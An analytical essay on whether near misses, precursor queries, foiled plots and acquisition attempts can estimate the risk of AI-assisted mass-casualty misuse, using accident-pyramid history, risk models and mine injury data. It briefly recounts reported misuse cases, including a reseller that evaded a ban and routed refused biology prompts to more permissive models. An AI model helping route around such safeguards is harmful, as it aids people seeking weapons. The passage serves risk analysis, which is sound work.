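# Near misses and precursor attempts as evidence about catastrophic AI misuse

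## What near misses and precursors are, and what they are asked to show

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either by chance or because a safeguard worked. Airlines, railways and factories keep records of near misses because serious accidents are too few to learn much from, and because the people in a near miss survive to explain what happened. Some people hope similar records can help address catastrophic AI misuse, meaning the deliberate use of an AI system that contributes to mass death or comparable irreversible harm. The usual example is a biological attack carried out with an AI model's help.

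No catastrophic attack using AI is on record. An insurer can estimate the rate of house fires by dividing the number of fires by the number of years, but the same calculation here gives zero, which is not a believable estimate of the danger. A few years without an attack are also little evidence of the true rate. If attacks arrive at random at a constant average rate, the probability of four years without one is about 67 percent at a rate of one per decade and 99.6 percent at one per thousand years. The record is compatible with both rates, though they differ a hundredfold. The real rate is also unlikely to be constant, since models and safeguards keep changing, which makes past years without an attack an even poorer guide.

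A precursor is an earlier or lesser event on a path that could lead to a catastrophe. Near misses are the precursors that came close. In 1961 a US bomber lost a wing over North Carolina and its two nuclear bombs fell. Three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb failed, and a single switch prevented the explosion. Most precursors are much further from harm. If someone planning a poisoning asks a chatbot where to buy a restricted ingredient and it refuses, that is a precursor but hardly a near miss.

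A proxy is a quantity that people can observe and use in place of one they cannot. A single refused request is an event, but the monthly total of refused requests becomes a proxy when someone uses it to estimate how likely an attack is. That use needs substantial justification.

### Queries, plots and purchases

Three kinds of event are the main candidates for near misses and precursors. The first is weapons-seeking queries, which are requests to an AI model for help that could bring a weapon closer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of how people had abused the company's Claude models, includes one from May 2026. A classifier, which is a program that screens requests, blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or enhanced property. Such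 work is dual-use because it can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic found the content and the military institute behind it worrying enough to investigate, but wrote that the people in its biology cases are working scientists and that it does not assert they intended harm. The company could therefore count the query but could not tell whether it was a step toward an attack.

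A foiled plot is a planned attack that somebody stops before the plotters can carry it out. A clear example is a group that police arrest after it has chosen a target and gathered materials. The label requires both an intention to attack and an interruption, and it is easy to apply too early. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the New York Times reporter Volz wrote that the company had disrupted several "potential plots" by scientists, but also reported that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. A database that counted those cases as foiled plots would include interruptions where there was no known plot.

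It can also be unclear whether an attempt was interrupted. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles and had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. The company had evidence that the group had built simulation tools that run without Claude, so the programme may well have continued after the bans.

An acquisition attempt is an effort to obtain weapons materials, equipment or know-how, whether or not it succeeds. In one case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find middlemen in mainland China and Hong Kong who could supply European-made goods with both civilian and military uses, and to draft emails that hid who the goods were for. Anthropic noted that each request looked mundane on its own, whether it involved a price quote, a tender document or a supplier lookup. The case concerned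 conventional military supply, but attempts to acquire materials for mass-casualty weapons would be similarly hard to spot.

These signals overlap. The Moscow manager tried to acquire goods by sending queries, so adding queries to acquisition attempts would count the same conduct twice. Some people still arrange the signals in a pyramid, with many queries at the bottom, fewer acquisition attempts above them, then a handful of plots, and the catastrophe at the top. The pyramid comes from factory safety, where it has a long and contested history.

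### The accident pyramid

Herbert William Heinrich, an assistant superintendent in the engineering and inspection division of the Travelers Insurance Company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Its best-known idea, as Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* retells it, is that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers have drawn this ratio as a triangle or pyramid ever since.

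Heinrich's categories cover milder events than most people assume. An accident in his sense could be a slip or a flying object that hurt nobody. A minor injury was a scratch or bruise that needed first aid. Manuele (2011) points out in *Reviewing Heinrich* that a major injury was any case reported to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner. Most of these were not deaths, or even fractures. The top of the original pyramid is therefore a fairly ordinary injury, and putting a fatality there, let alone a catastrophe, extends the idea well past what Heinrich counted.

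A generation later Frank Bird, who worked for another insurer, went through 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies. He added a layer for accidents that damaged property, and found one serious or disabling injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage. Like Heinrich, he thought it foolish to focus only on the few events that end in serious injury when hundreds of less serious ones offer a broader basis for controlling accidents.

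Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because nobody has found his files. He admitted that there were few data on minor injuries, let alone on accidents without injury. In the 1959 edition he said that the study behind the ratio covered more than 5,000 cases. Manuele calculated that this would require over 4,500 records of events in which no one was hurt, which firms of the time would rarely have written down. Heinrich may not have meant the ratio as a law. *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* (2011), a reading of the 1941 edition, cites a passage in which he concedes that the number of accidents without injury will probably never be known exactly, and another in which the ratio is 1 to 82 to 2,553.

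### Proportion and cause

The pyramid combines two claims. The first is that harmless events, minor injuries and serious injuries occur in a regular ratio. The second, called the common-cause hypothesis, is that minor and major events have the same causes, so reducing one reduces the other.

Minor and severe accidents can occur in a fixed ratio without sharing a cause, and can share a cause without occurring in a fixed ratio. A plant might have three hundred stumbles on the stairs and one chemical burn every year, but a new handrail would not prevent the burns. At a level crossing, every collision, mild or deadly, might begin with the same faulty warning light, but the share that kill people would depend on the train's speed and how many passengers it carries, and so would change with the timetable. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, blamed confusion between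 frequency, severity and causation for the way researchers had alternately supported and rejected the common-cause hypothesis.

Industry adopted the pyramid because managers expected that reducing the minor incidents at its base would also reduce the serious accidents at the top. A ratio counted once cannot show this, because the ratio may change as minor incidents become rarer. Whether it stays the same depends on what causes each kind of event, and injury statistics give some reason to doubt that it does.

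Heinrich changed his account of how alike the accidents have to be. Manuele compared the four editions and found, on a chart in the 1931 book, the sentence "The total of 330 accidents all have the same cause." Elsewhere Heinrich wrote more cautiously that the predominant causes of accidents without injury are, on average, identical with those of major injuries. By 1941 he had removed the sentence from the chart and was calling the 330 accidents "similar" and "of the same kind". In 1950 they also had to involve the same person. Heinrich explained none of these changes, and Manuele doubts that a database behind the ratio ever existed. He also shows that the later wording implies that a construction worker who backs through an unguarded floor opening on the tenth storey would have ten chances in eleven of escaping unhurt.

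Heinrich's way of assigning causes made it easier to find that small and large accidents had the same causes. In the research behind his figures on causes, he attributed each accident either to a person's unsafe act or to a mechanical fault, never to both. These categories are so broad that a bruise and a death will often fall into the same one.

*Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* interprets Heinrich more charitably. In its reading, his claim depends on the word "similar", and a safety manager who keeps that word in mind will not expect fewer slips and trips to prevent a refinery explosion. Many later users dropped the word. Michael Taubitz, who was global safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s, told Safety+Health that the exposures that killed workers there had nothing to do with sprains and strains, and that faith in the triangle was a huge barrier when he and his colleagues raised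 this with senior management.

Restoring the condition keeps the hypothesis from implying silly conclusions, but it also requires someone to decide in advance which minor events resemble the major one in the respect that matters. If the test of resemblance is having the same cause, the hypothesis is true by definition and predicts nothing.

The risk of deliberate misuse depends largely on a person's intent and ability, and neither is easy to see from outside. A vaccine researcher and a weapons maker can send a model the same words. According to Anthropic, overt malice is often a sign that an actor is not very sophisticated, since biology is dual-use and capable actors can present their questions as legitimate research. A count of openly hostile queries might therefore include mostly people who could never have carried out an attack.

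AI misuse also differs from factory accidents in that it involves an adversary who can try again, so a safeguard that stops one attempt may only postpone the next. For example, Anthropic connected the chikungunya request with a reseller platform whose operator regained access within days of a ban and modified the service to send biology prompts to more permissive models.

### Three uses of a precursor

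The most ambitious use of precursors is to estimate how often a catastrophe will happen. This requires a count of precursors and two other quantities: the conversion probability, which is the chance that a precursor of a given kind would have become a catastrophe, and the detection rate, which is the share of real precursors that someone notices and records. A factory can try to measure both for slips, because some slips end in injury and an observer on the shop floor could count the rest. No precursor has yet led to an AI-assisted mass killing, so the conversion probability has to be estimated from something other than the record of past attacks, and most of the disagreement about this use of precursors is over how to do that.

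A more modest use of precursor counts is to tell whether the danger is rising or falling. This doesn't require knowing the conversion probability or the detection rate, as long as both stay constant. If they do, twice as many precursors means roughly twice the danger. With AI there is little reason to expect that they will. Anthropic recently introduced new classifiers to detect and block traffic about high-yield explosives and weapons development. If the number of blocked requests on those subjects goes up next year, the reason could be more people seeking weapons or just a better filter. Counts can also fail to show a real increase in danger. If a new model gives more uplift, meaning a larger increase in what a person can do with AI help compared with the same person without it, the conversion probability could rise while the number of queries stays flat.

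Precursors can also reveal causes and weak safeguards. This doesn't require a ratio, since one case is enough if someone investigates it properly. The chikungunya investigation uncovered a service that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, which is worth knowing however rare the practice is. A weak form of the common-cause hypothesis must still hold, because the gap that the small event exposed must be one that could also allow a catastrophe. But an investigator can argue that point case by case, from the details of the safeguard.

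A record can be useful for one purpose and useless for another. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, and wrote that they are not typical misuse. They are valuable for finding weaknesses in safeguards, but they can't be used to estimate the rate of misuse. A monthly count of blocked requests might show a trend if the filter and definitions stay the same, but it might not show what caused the trend. Injury records, plot databases and chatbot logs each need to be judged separately on whether they can show a rate, a trend or causes.

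## Theory: from a count of precursors to a probability of catastrophe

To turn a count of precursors into an estimate of danger, an analyst multiplies the yearly number of each kind of precursor by its conversion probability and adds up the results:

expected catastrophes per year = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ + …

Here n₁ is the yearly number of precursors of one kind, p₁ is the chance that any one of them becomes a catastrophe, and so on for the other kinds. If 400 trains a year run through red signals, and one in 2,000 of these overruns ends in a fatal collision, the expected number of such collisions is 0.2 a year, or one every five years. When the expected number of catastrophes is as small as 0.01 a year, it almost equals the probability of at least one in a year. When it is one a year, that probability is about 63 percent, because some years would have several catastrophes and others none.

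For AI misuse, the conversion probability is the product of the probabilities of several steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI companies flag 10,000 queries a year about biological weapons, each from a different person. One in 100 of these people intends harm, which leaves 100. One in 50 of those tries to acquire materials, which leaves two. One in 200 of those attempts leads to a mass-casualty attack. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.01 a year, or one per century.

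The companies can count the 10,000 queries, and investigators might get a rough idea of how many senders mean harm. Nobody has observed the last two factors. If both are ten times higher (1 in 5 and 1 in 20), the estimate is one catastrophe a year. If both are ten times lower (1 in 500 and 1 in 2,000), it is one every ten thousand years. Counting the queries more accurately would barely narrow this range. If the true number were 12,000, the central estimate would go from 0.01 to 0.012 catastrophes a year.

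Four years without a catastrophic attack rule out the top of this range, because at a rate of one a year the probability of seeing none would be under 2 percent. But they are only weak evidence against rates of one per decade or lower, so the remaining range still spans a factor of a thousand.

### The same formula for nuclear terrorism

*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) uses a formula of this form, with acquisition attempts as the precursor. Its numerical example assumes two capable terrorist groups, each with a 30 percent chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a nuclear weapon or the material for one. An attempt has about a 20 percent chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, the group has a 40 percent chance of producing a working bomb, and then a 70 percent chance of delivering it. The conversion probability is the product of these three chances,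 5.6 percent, which gives a 3.4 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack per year and 29 percent over a decade.

Much of that figure depends on undetected attempts. Bunn put the known acquisition attempts at three to six in fifteen years, which for two groups means a 10 to 20 percent chance of an attempt per group per year. His example uses 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. With 15 percent, the middle of the known range, the same arithmetic gives about 16 percent over a decade, so the allowance nearly doubles the result.

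Bunn offered his values as one plausible set and invited readers to substitute their own. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) cites expert estimates of the yearly probability of nuclear terrorism that range from one in three billion to more than one in two. It attributes the spread to the kind of probability involved. A road-safety analyst can divide accidents by drivers, and anyone with the same data should get the same result. A probability of nuclear terrorism expresses how strongly an expert believes it will happen. Each expert's beliefs must be consistent with one another, but two experts can still disagree, whatever data they share.

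Downes and Hobbs conclude that numerical estimates of nuclear terrorism are misleading, and that models are better used to find out where people disagree. That use would also work well for AI misuse. Two analysts whose estimates differ a hundredfold could go through the chain and find that they disagree only about how many acquisition attempts succeed. They would then know what to study next. The numbers may still be useful for decisions, though. Bunn valued the damage from one attack at $4 trillion, so even a 1 percent chance per decade is an expected loss of $40 billion. A policy that costs far less than that and removes much of the risk can be worth having whether the chance is 1 percent or 29 percent.

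### Estimating a conversion probability

Engineers often estimate conversion probabilities for accidents that have never happened. They use probabilistic risk analysis, in which they break a system into parts and work out which combinations of failures would cause an accident. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell (2004) describes how her students at Stanford studied an airline's maintenance data. Rare maintenance errors sometimes made the flaps and slats on the front edge of a wing drop on one side during flight. No accident had followed, apparently because the drop had never come at a critical moment. The students calculated how likely a drop was during takeoff, landing or bad weather, and the airline changed its maintenance procedure.

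That calculation was possible because people know how long planes spend taking off and landing, and what a dropped flap does to them. Nobody knows as much about how often people give up after a chatbot refuses them, or how often a group with the right materials makes a mistake.

Even in engineering, the estimate can depend heavily on the choice of precursor. Around 1990 Paté-Cornell and a student analysed the heat-resistant tiles on the space shuttle. They used poorly bonded tiles that technicians had found during maintenance as the precursor, and put the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. NASA thought this too high and had a contractor redo the work, this time counting tiles lost in flight. One had come off in the first 68 flights, and the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, the estimate rose back to about 1 in 1,000.

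Paté-Cornell argues that the contractor chose a precursor with too few events to support an estimate. But a weakly bonded tile is further from disaster than a missing one, so using it requires more assumptions about what happens next. The same trade-off applies to AI misuse. Queries are plentiful but far from an attack. Acquisition attempts are much closer, but may be so rare that one more or one fewer in a year changes the estimate substantially.

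This kind of analysis also covers only the paths that someone thought to include. Paté-Cornell notes that her study generally left out the reinforced carbon on the shuttle's wing edges, where debris seems to have first struck *Columbia* before it broke up in 2003.

### What near misses add to an estimate

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with an estimate, called a prior, and shifts it toward values that would have made the new evidence more likely. The risk analyst Stan Kaplan applied this method to near misses in 1990, and Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh published an analysis of accident precursors the same year. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) summarises Bier and Mosleh's point that a precursor without an accident is ambiguous, because its occurrence is a sign of danger but its harmless ending is a sign of safety.

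An invented example shows how both can be true. An analyst expects one near miss a year at a plant and thinks one in ten would become an accident, which gives 0.1 accidents a year. The analyst holds both beliefs tentatively, giving the first as much weight as a record of two near misses in two years, and the second as much as a record of one accident in ten near misses. Over the next year the plant has six near misses and no accident. The combined record is now eight near misses in three years, or about 2.7 a year, and one accident in sixteen near misses. Multiplying the two rates gives about 0.17 accidents a year, two-thirds higher than the original estimate. If the analyst had ignored the fact that the six near misses ended harmlessly, the estimate would have risen to about 0.27.

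Now suppose the analyst already knew from long experience that the plant has six near misses a year. The analyst learns only that six more ended harmlessly, so the estimate falls from 0.6 accidents a year to about 0.38. The same six events therefore raise the estimate if the analyst didn't expect so many, and lower it if the only new information is that they ended harmlessly.

People easily take too much comfort from harmless outcomes. Pieces of insulating foam struck the space shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions with usable photographs. According to the National Academy of Engineering, NASA staff came to treat these strikes as normal because shuttles kept returning safely, until a strike destroyed *Columbia*. Yet if one strike in a hundred were fatal, a run of 65 harmless ones would happen about half the time. The record therefore could not rule out a 1 percent chance of losing the crew, which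 is a terrible risk.

The evidence on AI misuse would be weaker still. Suppose investigators knew of ten serious attempts to acquire materials, none of which led to a catastrophe. The probability of that record is 60 percent if one attempt in 20 succeeds, 95 percent if one in 200 does, and 99.5 percent if one in 2,000 does. An analyst who started out thinking these three success rates equally likely would have learned little about which is right, so the final estimate would mostly reflect the prior.

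One remedy is to get the prior from data. In *Estimating Rate of Occurrence of Rare Events with Empirical Bayes*, Quigley, Bedford and Walls estimate the rates of rare railway events by using the records of a group of comparable events to form the prior for each one. Railways have many kinds of failure to pool, but it is much harder to say which events are comparable to an AI-assisted biological attack. Conventional bombings are numerous but have different bottlenecks, and past biological attacks are few and mostly predate useful AI.

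### Counting the same danger twice

The conversion formula gives a correct total only if it counts each possible catastrophe once. In the illustration with 10,000 queries, two people a year try to acquire materials, each with a 1 in 200 chance of success, which gives 0.01 catastrophes a year. The query term already includes this risk. If an analyst adds a separate term for acquisition attempts because they are also precursors, the formula counts the same risk twice and gives 0.02.

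The mistake is harder to notice when an accident needs two things to go wrong. Suppose a plant floods only if its main pump and its backup pump fail on the same day, and each fails independently on one day in ten. In 100 days, the main pump will fail about ten times, with a one in ten chance each time that the backup is also down, which gives one expected flood. The same calculation starting from the backup's failures gives another. Adding the two gives two expected floods, but the correct number is one, because both pumps fail together on only one day in a hundred. The US nuclear regulator's precursor programme, which scores reactor events by their chance of leading to core damage, has to deal with the same problem when it adds up its scores.

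For AI misuse, the safest approach is to count everyone at a single stage. An analyst who counts acquisition attempts should include those by people who never used a chatbot when estimating all attacks, but exclude them when estimating attacks that AI made possible. An analyst who counts queries needs to link accounts that belong to the same person or group, because otherwise one plotter with thirty accounts would be counted as thirty precursors.

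Multiplying probabilities along the chain can also mislead if each factor comes from a different population, because the product may not describe any real group of people. For example, people who intend harm and have laboratory training may be far more likely to attempt acquisition than people with only the intent. The National Academy of Engineering points out that precursor records can help here. If two failures tend to occur together, they will appear in the same event more often than a model that treats them as independent would predict. Investigators could look for the same pattern in misuse if they had enough cases.

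### Foiled plots and unseen ones

Suppose there are 20 real plots in a year. The police foil ten, and the other ten become attacks. The next year there are again 20 real plots, and the police foil all of them. Foiled plots have doubled, and attacks have fallen from ten to zero. Someone who measured danger by the number of foiled plots would conclude that the second year was twice as dangerous as the first.

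The police would also record 20 foiled plots if there were 40 plots and they stopped half, but then 20 attacks would succeed. To tell the two situations apart, an analyst needs to know either the total number of plots or the share that the police stop. For ordinary attacks, the analyst can work this out from the ones that succeed. Catastrophes this rare may not occur in either situation, so the analyst would have only the foiled plots as evidence.

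Some plots also leave no record, because the plotters lose interest or quarrel before anyone notices them. Others end because of an intervention that never becomes public. Paté-Cornell observes that when people recognise a signal and act in time, the result is rarely visible, especially in intelligence work.

If analysts know the detection rate, they can estimate the total number of events by dividing the recorded number by that rate. Paté-Cornell's group did this with an Australian database of anonymous reports by anaesthetists. The database contained 80 reports of a disconnected breathing circuit, and the group assumed that anaesthetists reported 10 percent of such events, which implies a total of 800. For severe allergic reactions it assumed 20 percent. Any error in the assumed rate makes the estimated total wrong too.

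It also works properly only if the events that people notice are about as dangerous as the ones they miss. Consider 100 plotters, again with invented numbers. Ninety are clumsy, and each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Ten are careful, and each would have a 1 in 100 chance. Investigators detect nine in ten of the clumsy plotters but only one in ten of the careful ones, so they find 82 people in all. If they scale the average danger of those 82 up to all 100 plotters, they get 0.022 expected catastrophes. The true figure is 0.109, about five times as high, because nearly all the danger comes from the careful plotters, most of whom they missed.

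Detection also depends on what people want to record. The National Academy of Engineering notes that a company that documents a precursor but fails to act on it may face greater liability if an accident follows, so some organisations prefer to pass on such news orally. AI companies may face a similar incentive. The reporting threshold also matters, because a high one leaves novel dangers unreported and a low one can overwhelm the people who read the reports with false alarms.

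### A test from medicine

Medical researchers face a version of the proxy problem when a trial would take too long or need too many patients to measure deaths. They instead measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which they call a surrogate endpoint. A surrogate can correlate with the outcome and still be badly misleading. In the late 1980s, an American trial gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were known to predict death. The drugs did suppress them, but patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate than those on a placebo.

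Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a much stricter test. A surrogate is valid if, once researchers know how a patient has done on it, knowing which treatment the patient received gives no further information about the risk of the true outcome. With S for the patient's history on the surrogate:

risk of the outcome, given S and the treatment = risk of the outcome, given S alone

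The treatment's whole effect on the outcome must pass through the surrogate. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and the treatment's changes to the surrogate must not cancel out. The heart drugs failed because they affected survival in a way that did not show up as irregular beats.

Whether a surrogate is valid depends on the treatment. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. So it makes little sense to ask whether weapons-seeking queries are a good proxy for catastrophic misuse without specifying an intervention.

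A monthly count of weapons queries fails Prentice's test when a company lowers it by banning the users who ask. The test requires that the ban reduce the danger only by reducing queries, and that two people with the same query history be equally dangerous whether or not the company has banned them. But suppose two people each sent ten worrying queries in January and none in February, one because they lost interest and the other because they were banned. The banned person is almost certainly the more dangerous, since they may be using another company's model or one that runs on a home computer.

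The size of the error depends on how many people go elsewhere. If a company bans 80 of 100 would-be attackers and 60 of those switch to another service, its own count falls by 80 percent, but the number of people still seeking help falls by only 20 percent. Bans can also teach people to phrase their requests more innocently, which lowers the count without reducing the danger. The count can also understate a benefit. If the company passes what it knows to the police and they arrest someone, the danger may fall by more than the count does. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model might make everyone less capable while the number of queries stays the same.

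Prentice describes another difficulty in breast cancer screening, where researchers wanted to use diagnoses of "advanced" cancer as a surrogate for deaths. The category has to be broad enough that women outside it have almost no risk of dying of the disease, and narrow enough that women inside it have the same risk whether or not they were screened. Broadening the category to meet the first condition makes the second harder to meet. A company that defines a "dangerous query" has much the same problem. A narrow definition misses capable people who ask careful questions, and a broad one groups them with students and novelists, so a ban can change the mix of people behind the count as well as their number.

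Many statisticians consider the test too demanding. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls its main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trial reports, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Later methods require less, for instance that the treatment affect the outcome only in people whose surrogate it also changed, and that the surrogate predict the outcome well in future trials.

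Medicine can relax the standard because researchers can check a surrogate against deaths in completed trials, but there are no AI-assisted catastrophes to check a query count against. Companies can still look for ways misuse can bypass the proxy and measure some of them. If several companies shared information about banned users, they could find out how many had moved from one company to another. A combined count would also fall less when users moved between them, though it would still miss people who switched to models on their own computers.

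### Attackers who choose, hide and adapt

Risk analysts developed most of these methods for machines and natural hazards. Attackers, unlike these, may change their behaviour in response to a risk assessment. The issue became contentious with the US Department of Homeland Security's first bioterrorism risk assessment, finished in 2006, which ranked 28 biological agents. Experts gave a probability for each step of an attack, such as the choice of target and the acquisition of a pathogen, much as they would for a reactor failure. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised the assessment on many grounds, including mathematical mistakes and the treatment of terrorist behaviour.

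Parnell, Borio and colleagues, who had all served on the committee behind that review, objected in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) that multiplying many small probabilities makes each threat look negligible. They wrote that experts using this method would have dismissed the September 11 plot, because they would have given low probabilities to those particular towers as the target and to planes as the weapon.

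This part of their argument is weaker than it seems. Any precisely described plan is improbable, which isn't a problem if the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the plans. Their stronger point is that attackers pick whichever plan looks best given the obstacles, so the probabilities change when the obstacles do.

For example, suppose attackers use route A 80 percent of the time, with a 10 percent chance of success, and route B 20 percent of the time, with an 8 percent chance. The overall chance of success per attempt is 9.6 percent. If the authorities close route A, a model with fixed probabilities leaves only route B's contribution of 1.6 percent, so the estimated chance of success falls by five-sixths. But if everyone who would have used route A switches to route B, the chance of success is 8 percent, a fall of only one-sixth.

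*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows that a risk assessment can undermine itself by influencing the attacker. In one example, an attacker learns how the defender has ranked five possible attacks. The attacker avoids the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which seem unlikely to work, and carries out the middle one. In another, an attacker who doesn't know what will work chooses the defender's top-ranked option, so even a random ranking would turn out to be right.

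Their main example works even if the attacker never sees the defender's analysis. Plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B has 60 percent. A defender who treats these probabilities as fixed expects plan B and spends everything on guarding against it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B would work, there is a 40 percent chance that the attacker learns it would not and turns to plan A. Under the casualty figures that Brown and Cox assume, defending only against plan B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defences saves 576,000. The difference is only about 7 percent, but it comes entirely from what the attacker might learn, which the defender's probabilities left out.

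Defenders of the department's approach suggested that intelligence analysts could allow for what terrorists know when estimating the probabilities. Brown and Cox replied that such estimates may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts do not. They recommended preparing for a range of probabilities for the attacker's actions instead of a single best guess.

Patient attackers may be the most troubling case for precursor counts. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. Such a person might produce few precursors over several years, each with a high conversion probability. If monitoring drives out careless plotters and leaves patient ones, the count will fall much faster than the danger. Publishing what the monitors look for could have a similar effect, because the most capable attackers are probably the best able to use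 that information.

Attackers can change much of a plan, but not all of it. Someone planning a biological attack can choose among chatbots, suppliers and targets, but still needs an organism, the skill to work with it, a place to work and money. Every plan has to pass through some of these bottlenecks, so it is harder for attackers to avoid producing precursors near them than to avoid asking suspicious questions. For this reason, Paté-Cornell recommends monitoring the supply chains of potential terrorist groups, including their people, skills, materials, cash, transport and communications. Similarly, attackers in Bunn's model can get nuclear material in four ways, but they all need it to build a bomb.

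Adaptation can also help the defender. Bunn expects groups to make fewer attempts when they think their chances are poor. In Brown and Cox's example, an attack is certain if the attacker can't research both plans, but its probability is 72 percent if they can, because the research sometimes shows that neither plan would work. Real attackers also seem to exploit weaknesses less thoroughly than the theory implies. Bunn found no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a nuclear site from outside in a clear attempt to steal weapons or material. He called this something of a puzzle, since some research reactors with bomb-grade uranium had very little security.

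The case for shared bottlenecks seems strong enough to make precursors useful for learning where attackers get stuck and which safeguards they get around. It gives much weaker support for estimating the rate of catastrophe, because bottlenecks can change. If most groups used to fail because they lacked a trained biologist, attempts to recruit one were a good precursor. If an AI model ever becomes able to do the biologist's work, those attempts could stop while the danger grows.

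## Workplace injury records: tests of the accident pyramid

The accident pyramid claims that minor incidents and deaths occur in a regular ratio and have common causes. Workplaces are a good setting for testing both claims because enough people die at work for researchers to check whether minor incidents predict deaths.

The ratio of minor to serious incidents varies between industries and over time. Rebbitt (2014), in *Pyramid Power*, collected figures from the British safety regulator. For every reportable injury, there were 48 incidents without injury in food manufacturing, 126 in oil production, 195 in a hospital and 3,569 in construction. British surveys found 12 less serious injuries for every major one in 1990, and 20 in 1995–96. A particular firm therefore can't use Heinrich's ratio to predict how many deaths to expect. But minor incidents might still be useful evidence if workplaces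 with more of them also tend to have more deaths.

### Deaths in American mines

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) tested whether a mine's lesser incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next, using records from 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012. Mines must report deaths and injuries to a federal regulator, along with certain dangerous events, such as roof falls and unplanned explosions, even if nobody is hurt. Of these mines, 574 had at least one year with a death, and some had several, for a total of 668 such years.

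They calculated an odds ratio for each of four classes of incident. An odds ratio of 1.10 means that each additional incident goes with 10 percent higher odds of a death the following year. They first looked at each class alone, then put all four into one model. That model also included hours worked, because a large mine will have more incidents of every kind.

| Class of incident | Number recorded | Odds ratio, class alone | Odds ratio, allowing for hours and other classes |
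|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury needing medical treatment only | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Each class of lesser incident, taken alone, was a statistically significant predictor of deaths, but much of this was due to mine size. In the combined model, a mine with 2.7 times as many working hours had about twice the odds of a death, and the two most common classes of injury added no measurable predictive power.

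The results only partly fit the pyramid, in which more severe incidents should predict deaths better. Disabling injuries had the largest effect and events without injury the smallest, but injuries that needed only treatment predicted deaths better than injuries that kept people off work. The raw counts don't form a pyramid, because the mines recorded over four times as many injuries that kept people off work as events without injury. This is presumably because mines have to report only the more alarming events without injury.

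Yorio and Moore calculated that 83 near misses would raise the risk of a death as much as one disabling injury. But odds ratios multiply, so the correct figure is about 25 using the first column of odds ratios and about 16 using the second. Even within one set of mines, how many small events raise the risk as much as one large event depends on the statistical model.

The pyramid pattern was clearer when the researchers measured severity by the total number of lost or restricted workdays at a mine in a year. Compared with mines that had none, the odds of a death the next year were 2.55 times as high at mines with 1 to 16 days, 6.30 times as high with 17 to 100, and 17.34 times as high with more than 100. Adjusting for hours worked reduced these ratios to 0.95, 1.75 and 2.69, and the first was no longer significant. The researchers had tried various groupings on the same data and chosen boundaries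 where the effect changed noticeably, so the clear differences between groups partly reflect that choice. When they instead used the average number of days per incident, only mines averaging more than ten days differed significantly from the rest after adjusting for hours worked.

They concluded that whether the triangle exists depends on how severity is defined, and that having fewer minor incidents should reduce deaths by some unknown amount. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second goes further than the data, which show that mines with more incidents have more deaths, not whether deaths fall when a mine tries to reduce its incidents.

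A follow-up by Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), *Lagging or leading*, covered 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, a period that overlaps with the earlier study's. This time, disabling injuries did not predict deaths once the researchers adjusted for hours worked, but the two more common classes of injury did, with odds ratios of 1.02 and 1.04. The studies' results may differ partly because the follow-up tested each class separately. Near misses, with an odds ratio of 1.03, were the only class that predicted deaths in both studies once hours were taken into account.

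It is not obvious why they did, because most near misses had a different cause from most deaths. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) lists the leading causes for the first set of mines. Roof falls made up 73 percent of near misses but only 9 percent of deaths. Vehicles and other powered haulage caused 29 percent of deaths but less than 1 percent of near misses. Handling materials caused almost half of the disabling injuries but was not among the ten leading causes of death.

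Near misses may predict deaths because a mine with many of them is badly run in general, or because they reflect the type of mine. Almost half the mines were sand and gravel operations, which generally work in the open and have no roof that could fall. The models adjusted for hours worked but not for the type of mine, so roof falls may predict deaths partly because underground mining is dangerous. If so, better roof support would prevent deaths from roof falls but do little to prevent haulage deaths.

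Near-miss counts can also rise because people report more. Yorio and colleagues found that mines reported 67 percent more near misses in the year after a death, while injuries did not rise detectably. They suggest that a death makes workers and managers more alert and more willing to report. A mine's records could therefore make it look more dangerous when its staff are becoming more careful.

### Minor injuries that could have killed

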